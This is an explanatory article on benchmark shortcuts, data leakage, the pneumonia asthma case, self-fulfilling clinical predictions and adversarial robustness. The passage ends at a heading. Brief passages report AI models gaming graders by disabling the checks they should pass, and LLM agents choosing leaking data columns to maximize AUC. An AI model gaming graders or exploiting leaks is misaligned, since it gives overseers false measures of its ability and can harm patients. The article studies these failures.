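# When safer or more interpretable AI models lose benchmarks because the metric rewards shortcuts

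## How a benchmark can reward a shortcut, and why a constrained model then loses

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare AI models. It consists of a set of tasks and a metric, which is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. The ability it is meant to measure is called the target skill. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these parts with GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark for language models. Its target skill is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its tasks are grade-school math word problems, and its metric is exact match, which means a model earns the point if its final answer is the same as the stored one. Because the score doesn't depend on the reasoning, a model that memorized the answer during training earns the same point as one that worked through the problem.

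A constrained model is an AI model that must meet a safety or interpretability requirement that its rivals do not. For example, a hospital may want a model whose workings a doctor can read, or a developer may train a model to withstand small disturbances in its input, to answer "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, or to keep to the rules of a task. Constrained models sometimes score below unconstrained ones. Sometimes the requirement does make a model less able, but a lower score alone does not show this, because the rival may have gained its extra points in a way that has little to do with the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

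### Shortcuts and leakage

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from school. Alice loves history and has spent weeks reading about Hannibal. Bob learned a book chapter by rote the night before the exam. One question asks how many elephants Hannibal had in his army and offers three numbers. Bob does better than Alice on questions like that. The exam is a benchmark, the grade is the score, and an understanding of history is presumably the target skill. Bob's rote learning is a shortcut, meaning a way to score that does not use the target skill and that fails when people want that skill, for instance when the teacher sets an essay. Alice is not strictly constrained, since nobody has forbidden her to cram, but she falls behind as a constrained model can, because the exam gives credit for rote learning that she did not do.

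Geirhos and colleagues used the name "shortcut learning" for many failures that earlier work had described under separate terms, such as dataset bias. To show how the problem arises, they trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but on pictures without it, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned position and ignored shape.

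At least three rules would have fitted those training pictures: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Researchers commonly split one collection of data at random into training and test sets, so an accidental pattern that helps in training also helps in the test, and the test score doesn't show which rule the model learned. The rules give different results only under a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used in training or testing and the data the model receives in use.

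Psychologists and examiners have long known about this problem. Geirhos and colleagues recall laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by color, although rats see color poorly, but were actually smelling the paint. In educational testing, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) uses the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for cases where stray clues let some people answer correctly without the ability being tested, or where a reading test uses a passage that some of them already know. Their scores then overstate that ability.

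One common source of shortcuts is leakage, which is information about the right answer that reaches the model in the test but would be unavailable or not allowed in real use. The definition goes back to Kaufman and colleagues' *Leakage in data mining* (2012). In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) mention a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. Such a model can score very well and still be no help with a new patient. Their survey found leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 scientific fields.

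Other shortcuts don't involve leakage. CAISI, a center for AI testing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides cheating in its evaluations into "solution contamination", where the model obtains the solution, and "grader gaming", where the model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. For example, a model can game the grader without any information about the right answer by writing a program that switches off the checks it should pass.

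### A simple model of the score

A little arithmetic shows how a less skilled model can come out ahead. Suppose that a model solves a share *s* of the tasks by the target skill. Of the remaining tasks, the metric accepts a shortcut on a share *a*. Where the shortcut is open, the model takes it with frequency *u*. The score *S* is then

*S* = *s* + (1 − *s*)·*a*·*u*

Suppose a constrained model solves 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks (*s* = 0.60) and never uses the shortcut (*u* = 0). It scores 0.60. A rival model solves only 50 tasks (*s* = 0.50). The metric accepts a shortcut on half of the other 50 (*a* = 0.5), and the rival takes it on 20 of those 25 (*u* = 0.8). The rival scores 0.70, beating the constrained model despite solving 10 fewer tasks.

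The example does not depend on finely chosen numbers. Write *s*₁ for the skill of the constrained model and *s*₂ for the lower skill of the rival. The rival comes out ahead whenever

*a*·*u* > (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / (1 − *s*₂)

Here the right-hand side is 0.10 / 0.50, or 0.2, while *a*·*u* is 0.4. With the same *a* and *u*, a rival that could solve only a third of the tasks would still match the constrained model's score. The factor (1 − *s*) also means that a shortcut adds the most points on hard benchmarks. At *a*·*u* = 0.4, a model that can solve 10 tasks in 100 gains 36 points from the shortcut, compared with 4 points for a model that can solve 90.

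*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure similar to the second term in the formula. The paper studies agents, meaning models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line, and subtracts an agent's score on a task without the shortcut from its score with it. It also explains why the shortcut distorts the score only when both *a* and *u* are above zero. For example, an answer file left open in the test environment has no effect on the score if the agent never uses it, or if the grader gives no credit for copied answers.

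A constraint can lower *u* by forbidding the shortcut, by penalizing reliance on the cue behind it during training, or by making the model readable enough for its developers to notice the cue and delete it. None of these methods guarantees that *u* falls to zero, and a constrained model may well use a shortcut that its constraint does not cover.

The formula is crude because it assumes that a model tries the shortcut only where skill fails, and that a failed attempt carries no penalty. More seriously, it treats skill as fixed, but a shortcut available in training may affect how much skill a model acquires. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the most common training objective for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, much as Bob has little reason to study differently while he keeps getting good grades.

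### Three explanations of a loss

A constrained model may lose because the metric rewarded a shortcut, as in the example above. It may also lose because the constraint reduced the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, or for an unrelated reason, such as less data, a smaller model or less time for tuning. An awkward test format can also lower its score. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a specific output format that can itself be hard for models, so a model may lose points only because of the format.

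These explanations imply different results for a closed-shortcut rerun, which repeats the test after researchers remove or block the shortcut. In the formula, this sets *a* to zero, so each model's score is its *s*. If the shortcut alone explained the rival's lead, the lead disappears and the ranking may reverse, putting the constrained model first. In the example, the scores become 0.60 and 0.50. If the constraint made the model worse at the task itself, or the constrained model was weaker to begin with, the rival keeps a lead.

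The rerun therefore cannot show whether the constraint lowers the model's score or the model is weaker for an unrelated reason. To tell these apart, the constrained model must also be compared with an otherwise identical version without the constraint, with the shortcut still unavailable.

| Why the constrained model lost | Rerun with the shortcut closed | Same model without the constraint, shortcut still closed |
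|---|---|---|
| The metric rewarded a shortcut | The rival's lead disappears, or the ranking reverses | No gain |
| The constraint had a real cost | The rival keeps a lead | The score rises |
| The model was weaker for an unrelated reason | The rival keeps a lead | No gain |

In practice, several causes contribute to the gap. Suppose a constrained model scores 0.60 and its rival 0.82. When the test is rerun with the shortcut removed, the rival drops to 0.70 and the constrained model still scores 0.60. The shortcut then accounts for 0.12 of the original 0.22 gap. If the constrained model is retrained without its constraint and scores 0.66 on the new test, the constraint accounts for another 0.06. The remaining 0.04 has some other cause.

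Political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the studies and found leakage in every paper that claimed such an advantage. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models were not meaningfully better than logistic regression. This undermines the claim that using the simpler method reduced accuracy.

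Retraining and retesting a model after removing a known shortcut can also mislead, because the model may switch to another shortcut. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of news articles in which the real ones all came from one news agency and the fake ones from other outlets. A shortcut-only baseline, a model given only the suspected cue, got a perfect score from the topic label without any of the text. Verma then removed the topic label, the agency's name and the duplicate articles, and retrained the main classifier. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The score stayed high because the classifier now relied on the publishers' general writing style, which deleting single words could not remove, rather than on whether the articles were true.

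Verma's classifier was linear, with a readable weight for every word. DistilBERT, a more powerful language model, beat it on the ordinary test. But when the topics changed, DistilBERT lost 12.9 points of average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones), while the linear model lost 5.2. The interpretable model won that comparison, but when Verma tried the models on a separately built collection of political claims, they all performed close to chance. A ranking reversal shows that the former winner depended more on the shortcut, but the new winner may still lack the target skill.

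### Why the judgment needs a stated use

Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on what the model is for. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". Prescriptions for the blood-pressure drugs are leakage if a doctor wants to know which patients will develop the condition, but they are good evidence if a health service wants to find people in its records who already have it. Messick makes the same point about testing people. Heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge make the scores of poor readers invalidly low, but those demands belong in the test if the score should predict success in a job that requires both reading and knowledge.

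*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews 287 papers to see how researchers decide which correlations are spurious. Only 12 papers relied on the statistical definition, which is that the correlation is not causal. The others objected to a correlation because it would not hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm (80), or was not what a human would use (53), and some gave more than one reason. Papers that required a correlation to hold on new data rarely specified which data. This is a serious omission because no correlation holds under every possible change, so every cue would count as a shortcut unless the relevant changes are specified.

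A cue can be useful without being a cause, so testing for causality can't safely replace stating what the model will be used for. Bell and Wang note that the brightness of the night and the height of the tide are correlated because both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, yet a model could forecast tides fairly well from the brightness. If a rule barred a model from using non-causal cues and its forecasts got worse, a rival that used the brightness would keep its advantage in actual use. Calling that advantage a shortcut would hide a real loss.

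A usable statement of a test's purpose has to specify at least the data the model will encounter, the information it will have when it answers, and, for agents, the actions it may take. Shao and colleagues observe that an agent repairing software has to read the project's files, but that reading a stored copy of the correct repair changes what the test measures. Both actions involve opening a file, so only the test's purpose distinguishes them.

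The timing of the statement also matters. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* guide (2026), tells evaluators to define precisely, and in advance, what they are measuring. Otherwise, anyone whose constrained model has lost can look through the rival's methods and call whatever worked a shortcut. Existing benchmarks often give little protection against this. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the articles defined the ability they wanted to measure, but only 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measured it.

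## Pneumonia risk models: an interpretable model and the asthma error

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Home treatment is much cheaper, and low-risk patients are usually more comfortable there. The models were meant to guide admission decisions, but the researchers had to test them on records of patients whom hospitals had already treated. On those records, a dangerous rule about asthma improved the score.

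### The patients and the models

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 US hospitals in the late 1980s. About 11% died in hospital. The records covered 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

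One of the eight was a logistic regression, which multiplies each finding by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of death. This was the constrained model, because a doctor can read its weights. The main alternative was a neural network with about 600 weights, which are very hard to interpret.

The main metric in 1997 matched the decision doctors faced. Each model picked a group of likely survivors, and its error rate was the share of that group who had died. When the group contained about 30% of all patients, every model's error rate was below 1.5%. For groups of 10% to 60% of patients, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other, so the readable model lost almost no accuracy by this measure.

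Later comparisons used the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with a tie counting as half. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so doubling every risk would not change it.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the neural network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on these records. On a second collection of patients the gap was much larger, with AUCs of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. Those two figures match the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), in which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues trained models on 1,601 patients and tested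 them on 686. Their models predicted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths.

The larger gap is a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. The logistic regression in the 2005 study scored 0.828 when trained on only 1,200 patients, but 0.774 when trained on all 1,601. More data should not normally make a model worse, and Cooper and colleagues suggested that their method of selecting variables might be the cause. A set of 35 if-then rules, which a doctor can also read, scored 0.851 when trained on all the training data. The best network scored 0.863, and the difference was not statistically significant.

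### The asthma rule

The project nevertheless rejected the neural network for use on patients and chose logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues trace this decision to a rule that a rule-learning program had found in one of the collections: pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. A doctor would expect the opposite, but the rule was true of the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

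The models received the findings from the start of the hospital stay and the final outcome, but not the treatment in between. Asthma therefore signaled that a patient was about to get intensive care. A model that learned this would rate asthmatics as low-risk, and doctors who followed it would send them home without the care that had kept such patients alive.

Cooper and colleagues stated in 1997 that they had records only of people treated in hospital, so they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails here. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have given ideal data, but they ruled it out as unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home.

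The logistic regression had learned the asthma rule too, but the team could correct it by changing one weight from negative to positive, or to zero. Caruana and colleagues were certain that the network had also learned it, although they inferred this from the rule-learning program and not from the network itself. They knew ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthma column, but they worried that it might have learned similar rules that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and the team could not easily have noticed.

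As far as anyone can tell, both the network and logistic regression had learned the asthma rule, so it probably helped both scores, and we can't conclude that the network won because of it. The rule affects the comparison once someone corrects it in only one of the models.

### Why the correction lowers the score

In an invented example, the hospitals hold back 1,000 records for testing, 200 of them from patients with asthma. Thanks to intensive care, only 10 of the patients with asthma died, compared with 90 of the other 800.

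A model could use only asthma to sort patients into high and low risk. Because this model has only two risk levels, its AUC is the average of the share of deaths in the high-risk group and the share of survivors in the low-risk group. The uncorrected model puts patients without asthma in the high-risk group, which contains 90 of the 100 deaths (0.90). The low-risk group contains 190 of the 900 survivors (0.21), so the AUC is about 0.56.

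If a doctor deletes the rule, all patients get the same score and the AUC falls to 0.50. If the doctor reverses it, so that asthma counts as high risk, the two shares become 0.10 and 0.79, and the AUC falls to 0.44.

Suppose next that asthmatics no longer go straight to intensive care, and that 40 of the 200 die instead of 10. Nothing changes for the other patients. There are now 130 deaths and 870 survivors, and the order of the models reverses:

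| Version of the model | AUC on the hospitals' held-out records | AUC without automatic intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers risk (as learned) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Asthma ignored | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Asthma raises risk (corrected) | 0.44 | 0.56 |

A real model uses many more findings, so one correction would lower its AUC far less, but would still lower it. On average, no ranking has a higher AUC than one that orders patients by their actual chance of dying under the care they received. Editing a model that has learned those chances correctly therefore can't raise its AUC on average, although AUC may rise by luck if the model is flawed or the test set is small.

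Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not help, because the asthmatics in them received the same intensive care. A test that removed the shortcut would need asthmatics who went without that care, and no ethical study would create such a group. The ranking reversal in the pneumonia case is therefore an inference from how asthmatics were treated, and nobody has measured it.

### Additive models that a doctor can edit

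Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a more flexible kind of readable model, a generalized additive model with pairwise terms. If *p* is the probability of death, the model has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The left side is the log odds, another way of writing a probability. The constant *β*₀ sets the average risk. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that shows how many points one finding, such as age, adds or subtracts. Each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of findings and can be drawn as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case with no pairs and only straight lines. The training program fits the single curves first, then looks for pairs that explain some of the remaining error. For pneumonia it kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

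A doctor can follow a prediction by adding up the points. An average risk of 10% corresponds to a score of about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the risk to about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, which raises the risk to 30% or higher.

The asthma curve again showed a lower risk. A doctor can delete it or redraw it so that asthma adds points. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the average prediction. Removing the asthma column and retraining would be less predictable. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves of correlated findings would then change. Those findings could then lower the predicted risk in asthma's place, much as writing style replaced the deleted labels in Verma's fake-news classifier.

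Caruana and colleagues found problems in the other curves that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected that these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve looked strange because the database had stored normal rates as zero, leaving no values between 40 and 120. However, the curves show only correlations, so the doctor has to explain them, and an edit based on a wrong explanation would make the model worse.

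Caruana and colleagues also tested the method on predicting which patients would return to a hospital within 30 days. That model used 3,956 findings and was trained on the records of 195,901 patients. The table compares its AUCs with those of random forests and LogitBoost, two methods that combine many small models and are hard to interpret.

| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
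|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, no pairs | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs ranked first on pneumonia and practically tied for first on hospital readmission, so its interpretability sacrificed almost no accuracy compared with the other models in the table. The table doesn't include a neural network, but according to a later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the additive model was as accurate as the best networks from the original pneumonia project.

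Logistic regression did lose accuracy, but the loss came from its limited form. It used broad categories that medical experts had defined, such as ages 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same categories, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its 0.014 lead over logistic regression. A model with more than 4,000 terms is hard to read as a whole, but a doctor can still see which terms matter most for one patient. The pneumonia AUCs in the table are for the models as trained, with the asthma rule still in them.

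### Accurate predictions that harm patients

If old records cannot expose a harmful rule, watching the model's AUC after a hospital starts using it may not expose the rule either. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that the AUC can stay the same or rise while the model does harm. In the invented asthma example, the uncorrected model's AUC would fall from 0.56 to 0.44, but only after 30 extra deaths.

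Their main example is a hospital that has given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It decides to treat only those predicted by a model to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so the model predicts poor survival for them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

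Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 patients have slow tumors and 100 have fast ones. While everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survive for six months, and the model's AUC is 0.60. After the change, 70 of the slow group still survive, but only 30 of the fast group do. Twenty more people have died, yet the AUC has risen to 0.70 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

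Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall once it guides treatment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They prove that a model is always self-fulfilling when the treatment harms nobody and doctors reserve it for patients with a good predicted outcome. If everyone used to get the treatment and the patients who lose it would have benefited, the model is also harmful. The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy on the old records. Their 2023 preprint also includes simulations in which a harmful model's AUC rises by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

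Conversely, a model's AUC can fall because the model helps patients. If doctors use its predictions to give an effective treatment to high-risk patients who previously got none, more of them survive, and the model's scores no longer separate survivors from patients who die as well. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

Calibration, the other common check, does not solve the problem. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk of death die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed any outcomes, so it was useless for choosing treatments. Their proofs assume a single yes-or-no finding and a past policy of treating everyone or no one, so they do not cover this case, where asthmatics already received different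 care.

They recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, and compares their patients' outcomes. Cooper and colleagues had proposed much the same for their pneumonia models in 1997. This design leaves the final decision with the doctor, unlike a trial that assigns patients to home or hospital at random.

### AI agents that build clinical models

Agents based on language models can now choose the data and train a clinical model themselves. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents build leakage into their models. The agents had to predict deaths in hospital from data that included columns filled in only after admission, such as the length of the stay and the procedures performed. The 2005 pneumonia study avoided this problem with length of stay by training its best network to predict it as an extra task, without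 ever using it as an input.

LeakBench uses simulated admissions with known leaks, 430,731 real admissions from the MIMIC-IV database, and 1.79 million from 12 Chinese hospitals. In the main experiment, on the simulated data, Bao and colleagues told agents to maximize the AUC and did not say when the prediction would be made. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each chose leaking columns in all 10 runs. When the instructions said to predict at admission and use no later information, neither chose one in any of 10 runs. In a smaller chat-based test, Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leak under both sets of instructions.

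Older models were less reliable. Even with the explicit instruction, GPT-4o used leaking columns in 4 of 10 runs and an earlier DeepSeek model used them in 9 of 10, although Bao and colleagues lack the full logs of those runs. A simple program with no language model, which kept adding whichever column improved the score most, also picked the leaking columns every time, so the score alone was enough to favor them. The agents without the instruction broke no rule, because nobody had told them what the model was for.

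Researchers can also remove the shortcut from these data by deleting the late columns and training again, which was impossible for asthma. Bao and colleagues report the results as AUPRC, a metric related to AUC that gives more weight to avoiding false alarms when deaths are rare. On the simulated data, a pipeline that used the leaks scored 0.45, and a logistic regression limited to information from admission scored 0.33. Without the leaks, the first pipeline fell to 0.27, below the logistic regression's unchanged 0.33. A hand-built pipeline that also avoided the leaks scored 0.25, so the leaks explained most, but not all, of the gap between it and the first pipeline.

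On MIMIC-IV, where 2% of patients died, leakage raised the AUPRC by 0.38 but the ordinary AUC by only 0.07. Someone comparing models by AUC could easily mistake the leaking model for a modest improvement.

LeakBench looks for leaks by checking when the hospital records each column and tracing any combined column back to its sources. This check still found the leak in all 10 runs after the researchers disguised the column names, whereas a list of forbidden names found it in none. The check relies on what an agent declares about a column's origin, and independent clinicians have not yet validated its rules. It would also allow the asthma column, because a hospital can know at admission that a patient has asthma.

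## Image classifiers trained to resist small perturbations

An image classifier sorts pictures into classes such as "frog" or "truck". Changes too small for a person to see can make an ordinary classifier confidently choose the wrong class, and a picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Developers can train a classifier to withstand such changes, but the resulting constrained model usually scores lower on unaltered pictures. Researchers can test image classifiers on both ordinary and altered pictures and compare the results, whereas nobody could ethically test the pneumonia models on asthmatics who went without intensive care.

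### Adversarial training and the drop in accuracy

Researchers usually let the attacker change each pixel value by at most a small amount, *ε*. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color photographs in ten classes, a common limit is 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker can alter them within the limit.

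Ordinary training looks for parameters *θ* that make the average loss small. The loss *L*(*x*, *y*; *θ*) measures how wrong the model is about a picture *x* with the label *y*. Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst permitted alteration *v* of each picture instead:

minimize over *θ* the average of [ max *L*(*x* + *v*, *y*; *θ*) over all *v* with every |*v*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* ]

The training program searches for the small change to an image that most increases the loss, adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the changed image, and then repeats both steps.

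Several groups had already seen adversarial training reduce standard accuracy, meaning accuracy on unperturbed images, when Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) tried to explain the drop in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. On CIFAR-10, their ordinarily trained model had a standard accuracy of 92.20%, and adversarial training reduced this more as the allowed perturbations got larger.

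| Limit per pixel | Standard accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy of the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Mixing unaltered pictures into the training at the largest limit raised standard accuracy to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%.

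With few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved standard accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as the researchers added images and eventually became a loss, so a shortage of data does not seem to explain the drop in accuracy.

### A case where robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues then built an artificial task in which the loss is unavoidable. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, *x*₁, equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. Each of *d* weak features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean *ηy* and variance 1, where *η* is small.

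Suppose *d* is 10,000 and *η* is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 still has mean 0.03*y*, but its standard deviation is only 0.01, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that takes the sign of this average is right about 99.9% of the time. If *p* is 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time.

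An attacker who can change each feature by 2*η*, here 0.06, can subtract 0.06*y* from every weak feature. Their mean becomes −0.03*y*, which is what it would be under the opposite label, so the averaging classifier is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same change cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

The problem affects every classifier, however cleverly it combines the features. Let *A* be a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs whose strong feature is right, and *B* its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − *δ*, then

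*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* ≤ *δ*

After the attack, the weak features all point to the opposite label. When the strong feature is right, the input looks like an ordinary one from the opposite class with a misleading strong feature. The classifier gives the true label only if it would misclassify that ordinary input, which happens with probability *B*. When the strong feature is wrong, the input looks like an ordinary one from the opposite class with a correct strong feature, and the classifier gives the true label with probability *A*. Its accuracy under attack is therefore *pB* + (1 − *p*)*A*.

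Multiplying the first inequality by *p*/(1 − *p*) gives

*p*²*A*/(1 − *p*) + *pB* ≤ *δp*/(1 − *p*)

Because *p* is at least one half, *p*²/(1 − *p*) is at least 1 − *p*. The left side is then at least as large as the accuracy under attack, so

robust accuracy ≤ *δ* · *p*/(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy (*δ* = 0.01) has a robust accuracy of at most 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19%. This limit rises to 76% at 96% standard accuracy and to 95% at 95% standard accuracy. The classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the 95% limit.

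Tsipras and colleagues also proved that training leads to these two extremes for a common kind of linear classifier. Ordinary training gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, so both accuracies equal *p*. The robust classifier would score more than four points lower on an ordinary test. More data would not help it, because the proof already assumes full knowledge of the data distribution.

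### Training on patterns that people do not notice

The artificial task doesn't show whether real photographs contain anything like the weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For a task with labels +1 and −1, they call a feature *f* useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive. A useful feature is robust if the correlation stays positive after the worst permitted alteration of each picture, and non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse it.

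The researchers took a training picture, say of a dog, and picked another class, say "cat". They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, then stored it with the label "cat". A person would still see a dog and think it was mislabeled. The researchers then trained a new model on these altered pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones.

One version of the experiment gave each picture a random new class, and the other used a fixed rule, such as relabeling every dog as a cat. The second version is the harder test because a model that learned the visible shapes would learn to call dogs cats, and it would then get the real dogs in the test wrong.

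| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (photographs in broad animal classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class picked by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%, so the models must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also helps with unaltered pictures. In the random version, a little of the accuracy may come from robust features, since the alterations can slightly strengthen those too. Goh measured this effect and found it small. The fixed-rule version avoids this objection because its visible features point to the wrong class.

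This experiment is close to a shortcut-only baseline, and a model can get a large share of the score from the suspected cue alone. It doesn't show that all adversarial examples exploit non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Nakkiran constructed some that don't, and a model can't learn to classify ordinary pictures from those examples.

### Shortcuts or real skill

Ilyas and colleagues treat non-robust features as real information about the pictures. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other equally predictive pattern. Non-robust features also help the model classify pictures it has never seen, so they can't be mere accidents of the training sample. On this view, adversarial training takes useful evidence away from the model, and the lower score is a real loss. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020),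 a philosophical paper, raises the possibility that people miss these features only because their eyesight or grasp of fine detail is too limited. It describes experiments with two kinds of adversarial example in which people agreed with the machine's label well above chance.

The features could be shortcuts because CIFAR-10's training and test pictures come from the same collection. If gathering or processing the photographs left a faint trace that differs between classes, the trace would help a model on both sets, just as position did for the stars and moons of Geirhos and colleagues. The relabeling experiment rules out accidents of the training sample, but not of the whole collection. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also disputes the first reading, and compares the features across several ways of training a model instead of judging them by classifier training alone.

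Whether these patterns count as shortcuts depends partly on how the classifier is used. Nobody has much reason to tamper with the pictures in an app that sorts holiday photographs. If the patterns also occur in users' photographs, they are a legitimate help, and a robust model that ignores them is worse at the job. But people who upload forbidden images have a strong reason to alter them to get past a filter. If they can reverse a pattern without visibly changing the picture, a filter that relies on that pattern can miss the images it is meant to block, so the pattern is a shortcut in that use.

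The ranking reverses on attacked pictures. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 92.20% to 0.00%, while the adversarially trained model still scored 41.93%. However, this test is harsher than rerunning the benchmark with the shortcut removed, because the attack also makes the cue misleading. The ordinary model may have learned a good deal about shapes and still score zero. For a gentler comparison, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the training set by rebuilding each picture to keep mainly the features a robust model uses. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a model with good accuracy on both unaltered and attacked test pictures.

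Tsipras and colleagues found some evidence that robust models use the features that people use. The pixels that most affect a robust model's answer tend to trace edges and other visible parts of the object, while those of an ordinary model look like noise. But Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found large differences between robust models and people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust models confidently chose different classes, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each of the four models tested matched a person's choice about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched it at least 85% of the time.

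The models' average had to be 50%, because people had to side with one of two models that disagreed, so the figure is less damning than it looks. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, give a better indication. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were still unusual, because Reznik and colleagues had selected them for fooling a robust model. Even so, a robust model can lose points on an ordinary benchmark without coming to see as people do.

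### Whether real pictures force the trade-off

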